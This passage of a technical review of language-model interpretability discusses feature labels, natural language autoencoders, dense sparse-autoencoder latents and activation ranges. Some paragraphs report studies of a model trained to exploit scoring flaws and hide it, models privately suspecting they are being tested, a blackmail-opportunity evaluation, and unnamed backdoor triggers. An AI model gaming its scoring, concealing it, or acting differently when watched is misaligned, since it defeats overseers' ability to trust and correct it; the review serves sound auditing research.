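| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a long description in ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, while a single existing word did much worse. The gap between the new word and the description is largest for the frequent use of "like". A limit of English clearly didn't cause that gap, because "uses the word 'like' a lot" is a short description of the behaviour, and Gemma failed to find it.

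These behaviours can't show that models have concepts without words, because the researchers described them all in English to create the training examples. A better candidate in the same paper is a new word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. That description defines the concept, but a person can learn almost nothing from it about what such responses look like. Training the new word worked, but giving the model a few examples in the prompt generally didn't.

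Oskin found that about three quarters of what drives a neuron had no name in the model's vocabulary, meaning that it did not fall on tokens that the embedding groups into a category. But when Oskin sorted this remainder by the earlier component that supplied each part, the parts fell into grammatical categories. Many of these categories have names in English, so a concept can be describable in words even if it has no name among the model's tokens.

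Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people wouldn't understand "lack" as a request for brevity. A feature label could likewise score well with a language-model simulator while misleading the people who read it. Trying a second simulator might not expose the problem, since "lack" shortened the answers of two different models.

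### Describing one moment instead of a dictionary entry

Both arguments so far still assume that each feature should have an entry of its own. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without the entries. Their method rewrites an internal state as a few paragraphs of English instead of a sum of dictionary directions. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer that turns states into text and a reconstructor that turns text back into states. Training repeats these steps:

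1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its internal state h at one token in one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector ĥ.
4. The squared distance between h and ĥ is the error. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

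The researchers report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − mean(|h − ĥ|²) / mean(|h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Text can be unreadable and still give a low error. In early runs, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as their FVE improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes from the original text, imagining what a language model would be thinking at that point. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for three Claude models.

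In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into states. Adding the difference between these states to the model's real state changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In this case, at least, the text described something that the model uses.

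The descriptions can also suggest ideas that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

A description of this kind only has to fit one token in one text, so the verbalizer can use different words when a direction means different things in different contexts. A label such as "legal clauses" makes predictions about every text, so a researcher can test it on new ones. But a researcher can't test a description of a single state this way unless someone turns it into a more general claim.

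### How much of a state fits into words

An FVE of 0.7 doesn't show that English can express 70 percent of a model's state, because the writer and the reader trained together and could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, so the information can't depend much on exact wording. Compressing a text into two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially. A single sentence would presumably keep even less of a whole state, though a reconstructor trained on short texts might recover more from them.

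Paraphrasing can't detect every code. If the verbalizer wrote about dogs whenever the text was a baking recipe, a French translation would still be about dogs. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test of such codes, in which Claude deliberately wrote bad guesses for the initial training. The resulting autoencoder reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as one that had started from plausible guesses, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Further training hardly corrected this, and it lowered the normal autoencoder's share of plausible statements from 21 to 7.6 percent. The test shows that a good reconstruction is possible from text that is nearly all wrong. However, these autoencoders were evidently much less reliable than Anthropic's appear to be, and the post leaves open whether the result holds at larger scale.

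The published FVE is not an upper limit either, since it was still rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps. However, models may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A model may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

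Slava Chalnev independently invented nearly the same method but was less impressed by the results. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, the texts for Qwen3-8B often got the broad topic and local context right but didn't look like good descriptions of what the model was thinking. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property directly from the state, always did better than the texts. Chalnev attributes this to how much information the text loses.

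### Whether rebuilding a state explains it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text does not explain a model's internal state merely because the state can be perfectly reconstructed from it. They imagine a description that makes two claims, first that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to locate the state, deleting the second would leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would matter only if the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Reconstruction therefore tests whether a text identifies a state, but not whether it describes the state's role correctly.

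An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may not settle this. They deleted individual claims from the verbalizer's texts and found that removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But all the claims were about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it. Removing a false claim on a related subject also hurt reconstruction more than removing a false claim on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help the reconstructor by being close to the subject, and that true claims help most because they are usually closest. The verbalizer's rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, which is hard to explain if reconstruction strongly favours true claims.

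Experiments that change the model's behaviour provide a better reply. In one, the system prompt rewards even numbers while the user asks for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that the evidence comes from changing the model, and that the reconstruction score could have been just as high for a wrong description. They also think the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards.

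This objection is convincing against the score but less so against the method as its inventors use it. They treat the texts as hypotheses, look for themes that recur across tokens, and check important claims in other ways. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less careful and presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

The disagreement matters most for claims that are hard to check, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The verbalizer's texts pointed to this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated it. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. They suggest editing each claim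 about a state's role, then reconstructing the state from both the original and the edited text. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

### Searching without a catalogue

One objection to this view is that people need fixed descriptions to search. With a labelled dictionary, an auditor can look up "deception" and check every text on which the matching latents are active. If each state has its own description instead, the auditor has to run a verbalizer before there is anything to look up.

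Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a complete catalogue of features would be worth having. They expect the number of features to become unmanageable in larger models. They also point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a satisfactory understanding of how it works. They think people should coin words for the concepts they need, as they do in ordinary language. This may suit exploratory research, but an auditor also has to worry about concepts nobody has thought to name.

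Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that their descriptions are searchable too, because they are plain text that another language model can search, group or summarise across many states. But each state takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes five million tokens of text, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. They therefore describe only a sample of tokens, which can miss things. In a test that gives Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, descriptions of 50 sampled tokens per response showed less suspicion of being tested than the model had openly stated. By contrast, checking whether a latent is active takes so little computation that researchers can do it on every token.

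But a catalogue can also have gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide that it did so. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents with a verbalizer could find the connection even without access to the model's training data.

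The verbalizer had an advantage in this audit because it started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the relevant knowledge. It may have drawn the idea from those weights instead of reading it from the state. The layer also mattered, since verbalizers for a later layer described particular habits but never mentioned the flaws in scoring. An auditor could reasonably use a verbalizer to find what to look for and a dictionary to check how often it occurs, if the dictionary has an entry for it.

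## Features that are active on much of the text

Some features are active on at least a tenth of all tokens, and a few on about half. Researchers call these features dense, and their labels are often vague. Dense features may be noise from training that needs no label, in which case they don't show that short labels are inadequate. They may also be real signals that the labelling pipeline is bad at finding.

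### Why the pipeline does badly on dense features

An explainer usually reads a few dozen excerpts at most, which is a tiny sample of what a dense feature does. In a million tokens, a feature active on one token in 10,000 has 100 activations, so the 20 strongest are a fifth of the total. A feature active on 40 percent of tokens has 400,000 activations, so the 20 strongest are only one in 20,000. If this dense feature grows stronger over the course of a document, its top excerpts will come from the ends of long documents, and the explainer will see closing lines about unrelated subjects. Sampling from the whole activation range doesn't help much, because a 32-token excerpt doesn't show how far into the document it begins.

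Detection is also hard to apply to these features, because it needs excerpts in which the feature is inactive. If a feature were active on 40 percent of tokens at random, only about one 32-token excerpt in 13 million would contain no activation. Real activations tend to come in runs, so inactive excerpts exist, but they may be unusual text.

A label for a dense feature also has much more to predict. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, its on-off signal carries at most

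H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. This comes to 0.97 bits for a feature active on 40 percent of tokens, and about 0.0015 bits for one active on one token in 10,000. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 971 bits against 1.5. The formula treats tokens as independent, which overstates the amount for a feature that stays on for long stretches. If the 40 percent feature stayed on for 20 tokens at a time on average, and switched at random, it would carry about 0.24 bits per token. That is still some 160 times as much as the rare feature.

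A feature that carries more information doesn't always need a longer description. A feature that is active on every noun and nothing else could carry nearly a bit per token, and "active on nouns" would describe exactly when it is active. But a poor label leads to more errors when the feature is dense. Predicting "inactive" everywhere would be right on 99.99 percent of tokens for a feature active on 0.01 percent of them, but on only 60 percent for a feature active on 40 percent. The bits-per-token figure also leaves out how strongly a feature activates.

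### Removing the dense directions

Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same dense latents in GPT-2 small. The two densest were active on roughly 40 and 35 percent of tokens, and one was stronger later in the text, the other earlier. The ten densest latents often included pairs with nearly opposite dictionary directions. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, so they suspected a training failure in which one latent merely cancels stray activations of the other.

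In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and identified the directions its dense latents cover. They then deleted those directions from the model's internal states and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training produced dense latents by itself, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. Deleting the directions of an equal number of sparse latents didn't prevent dense latents from appearing. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

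The experiment by Sun and colleagues is good evidence that the internal states contain something that autoencoders represent densely. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this information, because a large but useless component of the state would produce the same result. They ran the experiment only on the last layer, and the model's last two layers have a greater number of dense latents than the middle ones.

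In the public dictionary that Sun and colleagues used for the same layer, only about 100 of 16,384 latents are dense. But each of these is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, so an average token has at least ten of them active.

### Two latents for one line

The opposites that Gao and colleagues noticed turn out to be common among dense latents. From the latents' reading directions r and dictionary directions v, Sun and colleagues gave latent i the score

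sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) · cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

When two latents are opposites, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Most latents that are active on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found none.

The pairs probably arise because a latent's activation can't be negative. If a signal in the model varies evenly between −1 and 1, an autoencoder could set its constant at −1 and use one latent for the distance above it. That latent would be on nearly all the time, with an average activation of 1. Or the autoencoder could set the constant at 0 and use one latent for positive values and another for negative values. Their activations would add up to only 0.5 on average, so an autoencoder penalized for total activation should learn the pair. Dorrell (2026), in *How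 Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a similar conclusion from a solvable model of data that vary along a single line, and attributes the opposed pairs to the training objective.

So the signal can belong to the model even though the autoencoder splits it into two latents. Some support for this comes from a related method, the cross-layer transcoder, which is a dictionary that reproduces what a model's layers compute instead of the states between them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports no opposed pairs among the dense features of a transcoder with 30 million entries.

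Separate labels for the two halves of a pair don't show that they form a single line. "Late in the document" and "early in the document" are reasonable labels, but "distance from the start of the document" describes both latents and gives some indication of how strongly they activate. Some newer autoencoders avoid the split by allowing negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the activations with the largest size, whatever their sign, so one latent can represent a contrast such as male and female. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) merges opposed pairs in artificial data, using half as many dictionary entries. On real language and vision models, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK produced the most stable dictionaries but reconstructed the states less accurately than the ordinary version.

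The dictionary may also mix several dense signals together, so it matters whether its latents are stable across training runs. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the main study, compared autoencoders that started from different random values. Their dense latents covered the same directions as a group but differed individually. Suppose the model represents both the position of a word and whether it is a noun. One autoencoder might learn a latent for each, while another might learn one latent for their sum and one for their difference. Both would reconstruct the states equally well, but only the first would have latents that are easy to label. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that a description of an unstable latent may not apply to another training run.

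### Measurements that made sense of dense latents

Sun and colleagues mostly looked for signals that excerpts can't show. They examined dictionaries from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and sorted the dense latents into types, using a different test for each type.

A latent counted as tracking position if, across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, the state's component along the latent's direction had a rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Adding line breaks for formatting didn't disturb one latent that tracked paragraphs, so that latent seems to follow the actual paragraph rather than the line-break character. Plotting the distances makes it easy to write a description such as "strongest at the start of a paragraph", but for latents near the cutoff that description would leave most of the behaviour unexplained,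 because a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in rank.

**Output uncertainty.** The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Some directions of the internal state have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts, and 40 percent of the dense latents in the layer 25 dictionary get a substantial part of their input from these directions. The excerpts for these latents are hard to interpret, and the tokens they promote are mostly rare ones that the model barely learned. But Sun and colleagues found that removing some of these latents' directions from the state changed the entropy much more than removing those of randomly chosen latents. The combined activation of one opposed pair of latents followed the entropy closely.

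The mechanism depends on a rescaling step just before the output. If the useful part of a state has length 3 and the rest is perpendicular to it with length 4, the whole has length 5, and rescaling it to 1 leaves the useful part at 0.6. Without the rest, the useful part would be 1, so the differences between token scores would be larger and the entropy of the prediction lower. Removing the pair did lower the entropy, and the effect shrank considerably when Sun and colleagues kept the rescaling fixed.

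The short description "stronger when the model is unsure of the next token" would fit such a pair. A simulator might still predict the pair's activations badly, because it would have to guess how uncertain Gemma is at each token. Other latents in this group had a negligible effect on entropy, so knowing that a latent uses these directions is not enough to explain it.

**First letters.** Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each latent promotes most and the 100 that it suppresses most. They checked whether at least 90 percent of the tokens on either list began with the same character. Twenty-one of the dense latents at layer 25, about a fifth, met this criterion. For one of them, 98 of the 100 tokens on one list begin with R.

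"Promotes tokens that begin with R" is a good description of what the latent does, but not of when it is active. The latent for U is active on 11 percent of tokens, but far fewer English words begin with U, so it must often be active when the next word begins with something else.

**Part of speech.** Sun and colleagues tested whether a word's grammatical tag predicts when each latent is active, using about 200,000 tokens of tagged text. Narrow categories such as verbs were poor predictors. A broad category of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. AUC equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no predictor, so this rule does about as well as the typical label that Paulo and colleagues wrote for a latent in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two tests used different text. "Active on words that carry meaning, such as nouns and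 verbs" is a reasonable label for these latents, but it doesn't describe how strongly they activate, and it is wrong about whether they are active in about a fifth of cases.

A pair of latents pointing in opposite directions usually reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which the internal states vary most. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't remove these latents. The description "follows the direction of greatest variation" is true of them, but a reader couldn't use it to predict their activations on any text.

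Another type, context-binding latents, seems to track a different topic in each document.

| Type | Evidence for the description | Sentence available | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation with distance | Yes | Often most of the variation |
| Output uncertainty | Effect on entropy | Yes, for some | A way for the reader to know the model's uncertainty |
| First letters | List of promoted or suppressed tokens | Yes, for the effect | When the latent is active |
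| Part of speech | Grammatical tags | Yes | Strength and many exceptions |
| Main direction | Geometry of the states | Not about text | Any link to the text |

For the types in the first four rows, the explainer failed mainly because its excerpts contained no distances, entropies or lists of promoted tokens, not because of the limits of English. This supports the view that the pipeline is to blame for bad labels, though Sun and colleagues did not check how well a reader could predict activations from English sentences describing these types. A program, unlike a semantic regex, could also represent how strongly a position latent activates by returning a number that grows with the distance.

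### The dense latents that nobody has explained

Sun and colleagues write that they explained less than half of the dense latents. Even that share overstates how many can be described in one sentence, because it includes latents on the main direction of variation and others that passed a geometric test but have no known role. The share also depends on the cutoffs, which Sun and colleagues chose to illustrate the types, and they don't expect the tests to be perfect.

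The unexplained latents could be real signals, mixtures of real signals, or what Sun and colleagues call a noisy aggregation of sparse features. In the last case, a short label would fail because there is no single thing to describe. Several descriptions might work for a mixture, but only if each part can be described.

Anthropic had somewhat more success with the ten densest features of its transcoder, finding plausible interpretations for six. Many involved simple spelling or grammar, such as commas, line breaks and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. Anthropic suspects that all ten have some interpretable role, because training could have used the 30 million available entries to break them into more specific features but didn't. This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary findings.

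It can also help to compare how often a latent is active in different kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) measured this in separate collections of text in different languages. It found latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens in one language and much less often in the others. Someone who saw excerpts only from that language might choose a vague label about common words, while "active on text in this language" would be short and much more accurate. Such a latent may not look dense in mostly English text, so its density depends on the text researchers use to measure it.

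### Training autoencoders without dense latents

Another response is to stop autoencoders from learning dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual sparsity penalty counts the average number of active latents and ignores how the activity is distributed. One latent active on 40 percent of tokens costs the same as four latents active on 10 percent each. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's activation density f. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

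Σ (f + f²/f₀)

where f₀ sets the density at which the second term becomes important. With f₀ at 0.1, the single latent costs 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, while the four together cost 4 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8.

On Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The label scores showed no clear pattern when every latent had equal weight. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each latent by how often it is active, and on that measure the new dictionaries tended to score better than the old ones.

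Weighting latents by how often they are active can change the average label score considerably. In a hypothetical dictionary of 16,384 latents, 100 are each active on 20 percent of tokens and have labels that score 0.2. The rest are each active on 0.2 percent of tokens and have labels that score 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.80, but the weighted average is 0.57, which is a better guide to the scores a researcher will see when looking up the latents active on a given token.

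Removing dense latents may not be a good idea, even if it improves scores. Smith and colleagues worry that the penalty may just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret, and the calculation above shows that the penalty does reward such a split. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* adds that dense latents may together represent a signal with several dimensions. Breaking them up could then move the dictionary further from the model's own features even as label scores improve.

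In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have since adopted this approach, adding a penalty on dense latents when they trained public dictionaries for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the penalty prevented dense features from forming. Researchers who use these dictionaries will therefore find fewer latents with bad labels, but the model may still contain the dense signals.

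Matryoshka training is instead meant to make dense latents cleaner. It requires the first part of an autoencoder's dictionary to reconstruct the state without the rest, which should preserve general concepts that narrower latents would otherwise take over. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts that this will make dense latents more meaningful, but its example, a latent for prepositions in Gemma 2 2B, is very noisy.

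### What would settle the dispute

Researchers can test whether the remaining dense latents are noise. If they are, removing their directions should affect the model's output no more than removing random directions of similar size, and the directions shouldn't recur when the autoencoder is retrained. Individual dense latents change between runs even when the signal is real, so researchers have to compare the whole set of directions.

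If the directions do recur and affect the output, researchers could measure many candidate signals on ordinary text, such as position, entropy, language and part of speech. They could then calculate how much of the variation along all the dense directions these signals together predict. This would avoid concluding that English can't describe a latent when the latent is only an arbitrary mixture of position and grammar. If a handful of named signals accounted for most of the variation, short descriptions would be adequate, though perhaps not one for each latent.

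To test whether the penalty removes noise or hides a signal, researchers could train two autoencoders on the same states, one with the penalty and one without, and try to recover position and entropy from the active latents of each. If recovering position took one latent without the penalty and dozens with it, the penalty would have spread the signal across latents. If position were missing from the latents but present in the reconstruction error, the dictionary would have lost it. Comparing Gemma Scope 2 with the results of Sun and colleagues can't answer the question, because they differ in both model and training method.

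## Features that mean different things at different strengths

A latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is often only weakly active. If the weak activations mostly come from texts about other bridges, they are weaker cases of the labelled concept, and adding a few words about strength would fix the label. If they mostly come from recipes, the latent has another meaning that the label leaves out. If they come from texts with nothing in common, they are probably noise, and no description could predict them. EleutherAI's finding that labels do worse on weak activations fits all three explanations.

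### Anthropic's checks across the activation range

At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Both studies examined text from across the activation range and found that features were less specific at low values. Bricken and colleagues thought it mattered most to interpret strong activations correctly, because they have larger effects on the model's predictions.

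The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples, out of concern that such names give a false sense of security. According to the post, when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

A label can describe a latent's largest contributions well and still be wrong about most of its activations. Suppose a latent labeled as being about a bridge is active on 1,000 tokens, at strength 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and at strength 1 on 900 unrelated tokens. The label is wrong about 90 percent of the activations, so it would mislead someone who came across the latent on a random token. But the bridge tokens account for 1,000 of the 1,900 units the latent adds to the reconstructed states, or 53 percent. They account for 92 percent of the squared activations, which are closer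 to what a correlation score measures.

### How much the weak activations affect the output

A strong activation has more effect than a weak one, but strong activations are much rarer. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. For the average neuron, the 0.2 percent of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5 percent of the total change, the top tenth for 31 percent, and the top half for 77 percent. A neuron therefore had nearly eight times as much effect on an image in the top 0.2 percent as on an average image, but an explainer shown only those images would miss almost all of the neuron's effect.

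La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found something similar in another image network. They divided activations into five ranges and masked one range at a time. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7 percent of the network's predictions, and masking any other range changed 11.6 to 13.8 percent. However, masking only the top 0.5 percent of activations changed 12.9 percent of predictions, which supports Anthropic's emphasis on strong activations.

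We can't apply these proportions directly to latents. Most latents are inactive on nearly all text, so a latent's whole effect usually comes from a small share of tokens. The image results don't show how that effect divides between weak and strong activations.

### Bell curves for different concepts

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for separate meanings within individual neurons of language models. They defined a neuron as a single component of a model's internal state and used the classes of labelled datasets as concepts, such as world, sports, business, and science and technology in a dataset of news stories. They recorded each neuron's activation once per text, in the next-to-last layer. For a given neuron, the activations for each class formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution with its own average.

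This suggested assigning a range of activations to each concept instead of a whole neuron. With μ as the average activation for a class and σ as the standard deviation, the range is

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

which contains about 98.8 percent of a bell curve. To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model unable to recognise one class. They either set the chosen neurons to zero on every text or did so only when an activation fell within the range for that class. They chose 30 percent of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and 50 percent in GPT-2 and BERT, an older model. DBPedia is a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The numbers are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

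| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

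In GPT-2 and Llama, masking the range did much less damage to the other classes than masking whole neurons, and less damage to ordinary text prediction. Llama's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 7.0 before masking. For the news classes, masking whole neurons raised it to 12.8, while masking ranges raised it to 8.0.

These results are useful for editing a model, but they are weaker evidence that the neuron has distinct meanings. The damage to the target class is nearly equal by design, because the range contains almost all of that class's activations. The range method also changes fewer activations on every other kind of text, so it should do less harm there even if the neuron has no distinct meanings. A fairer comparison would use other ranges that cover as many activations but are unrelated to the class.

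The ranges are also wide. If the activations for two classes form bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart, the range for one class contains about 93 percent of the other's activations. Half of the other class falls outside the range only once the averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. The paper's figures for Llama show a lot of overlap between concepts, although the abstract calls it minimal. On the news data, 28 percent of comparisons between two classes had an overlap above 75 percent, and only 18 percent had an overlap below 25 percent. On a dataset of emotions, the figures were 42 and 4 percent. BERT's classes were better separated than Llama's.

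Even well-separated bell curves can come from a single meaning. If a neuron's activation rises with the formality of a text, chat messages, news stories and contracts would each form a bell curve around a different average, but "more active on more formal text" would describe all three. Haider and colleagues give examples that could fit either reading. One neuron has middling activations on typical business stories. Stories about Oracle's database sales and a purchase of a chip designer fall near the top of its business range, and stories about stock exchanges and army contracts fall near the bottom. The neuron may represent a different concept at each level, or it may just become more active as business news becomes more technical. A language model picked out the themes in these texts after being told the classes and the position in the range, so the examples are only weak evidence for separate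 concepts.

### A separate description for each range

La Rosa and colleagues extended the idea by describing each range separately. They ran annotated photographs through ResNet-18 and used K-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "street AND NOT car", that best matched the image regions where the activation fell within that range.

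Some neurons responded to the same subject across their whole activation range, such as one that responds to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another neuron responds to different subjects in different ranges: windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random neurons by hand and judged that about 85 percent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations had found 31 percent.

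They warn that these judgments are subjective. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because a neuron with five formulas has more chances to include something unrelated. Suppose each range had the same 31 percent chance of an internally mixed formula, independently of the others. The share of neurons with at least one mixed formula would be

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84

Real ranges are not independent, and the inspection also compared formulas between ranges. Still, a rise from 31 to about 85 percent could occur even if meaning did not tend to change with strength.

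In the lowest range, 93 percent of neurons had a generic formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", as did 37 percent in the next range up. The same method produced formulas like these for every range of an untrained network, so they are probably what the search returns when there is no pattern to find. The paper doesn't say whether a generic formula counted as unrelated to the more specific ones. If so, many of the 85 percent could be neurons with one meaning and some noise.

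In a network whose activations can be negative, the generic formulas were most common in the middle range, which contains the values close to zero. They appeared for 95 percent of neurons there, but only 5 percent in both the lowest and highest ranges. This is good evidence that activations near zero often have no describable content, at least with these annotations.

Intermediate activations look more like fainter or broader cases of what produces the strongest ones. La Rosa and colleagues often saw general concepts such as "building" or "sky" at lower strengths and specific objects at higher ones. In images, lower activations tended to surround the object that produced the highest ones. Even at high strengths, the formulas leave most of the behaviour unexplained. The formula for the top range covered on average only 22 percent of the activations in that range.

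### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas of three concepts each can require a reader to keep track of 15 concepts, which interact in complicated ways. They instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

Here s(x) is the predicted activation on image x, P(c|x) is the probability that the image contains concept c, and the weight w is how much that concept raises the activation. A second model that matches images with phrases estimates the probabilities. A regression finds weights that predict the neuron's activation on all the images, including those where the activation is weak. A search adds a concept only if it improves the predictions enough, and keeps at most ten.

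One neuron's description is a weighted sum of words that begins with 2.78 times "snowmobile", 2.60 times "ski" and 1.97 times "sled". The neuron also responds less strongly to dogs, which methods based on the images that activate it most strongly missed. Another neuron responds to birds at nearly all strengths, but the kind of bird varies with the strength. "Birds" would be a good short label for it, though it would leave out which birds activate the neuron most strongly.

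On ResNet-50, predictions from the weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best single-label method. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and scored the result on a scale where 1 means that the network's loss didn't change and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best single labels scored 0.02, so even the weighted sums left out most of what matters to the network's output.

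Some of the gain may come from sources other than the weights. A weighted sum can contain more concepts than a single label, and Oikarinen and Weng fitted their sums to the whole activation range, while the competing methods concentrated on the strongest activations. Testing the same sums with equal weights would show how much accuracy comes from the information about strength.

### One feature in three formats

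An invented feature illustrates how the formats differ. Its activation is 9 on texts about volcanoes, 3 on texts about baking, and 9 on texts about both.

Two plain labels are plausible, "volcanoes" and "volcanoes or baking". A range table would list baking at 2 to 4 and volcanoes at 8 to 10. A weighted sum would be 9 times the probability of volcanoes plus 3 times the probability of baking. In the table below, a plain label predicts 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and the range table predicts the midpoint of the matching range.

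| Text | Actual | "Volcanoes" | "Volcanoes or baking" | Range table | Weighted sum |
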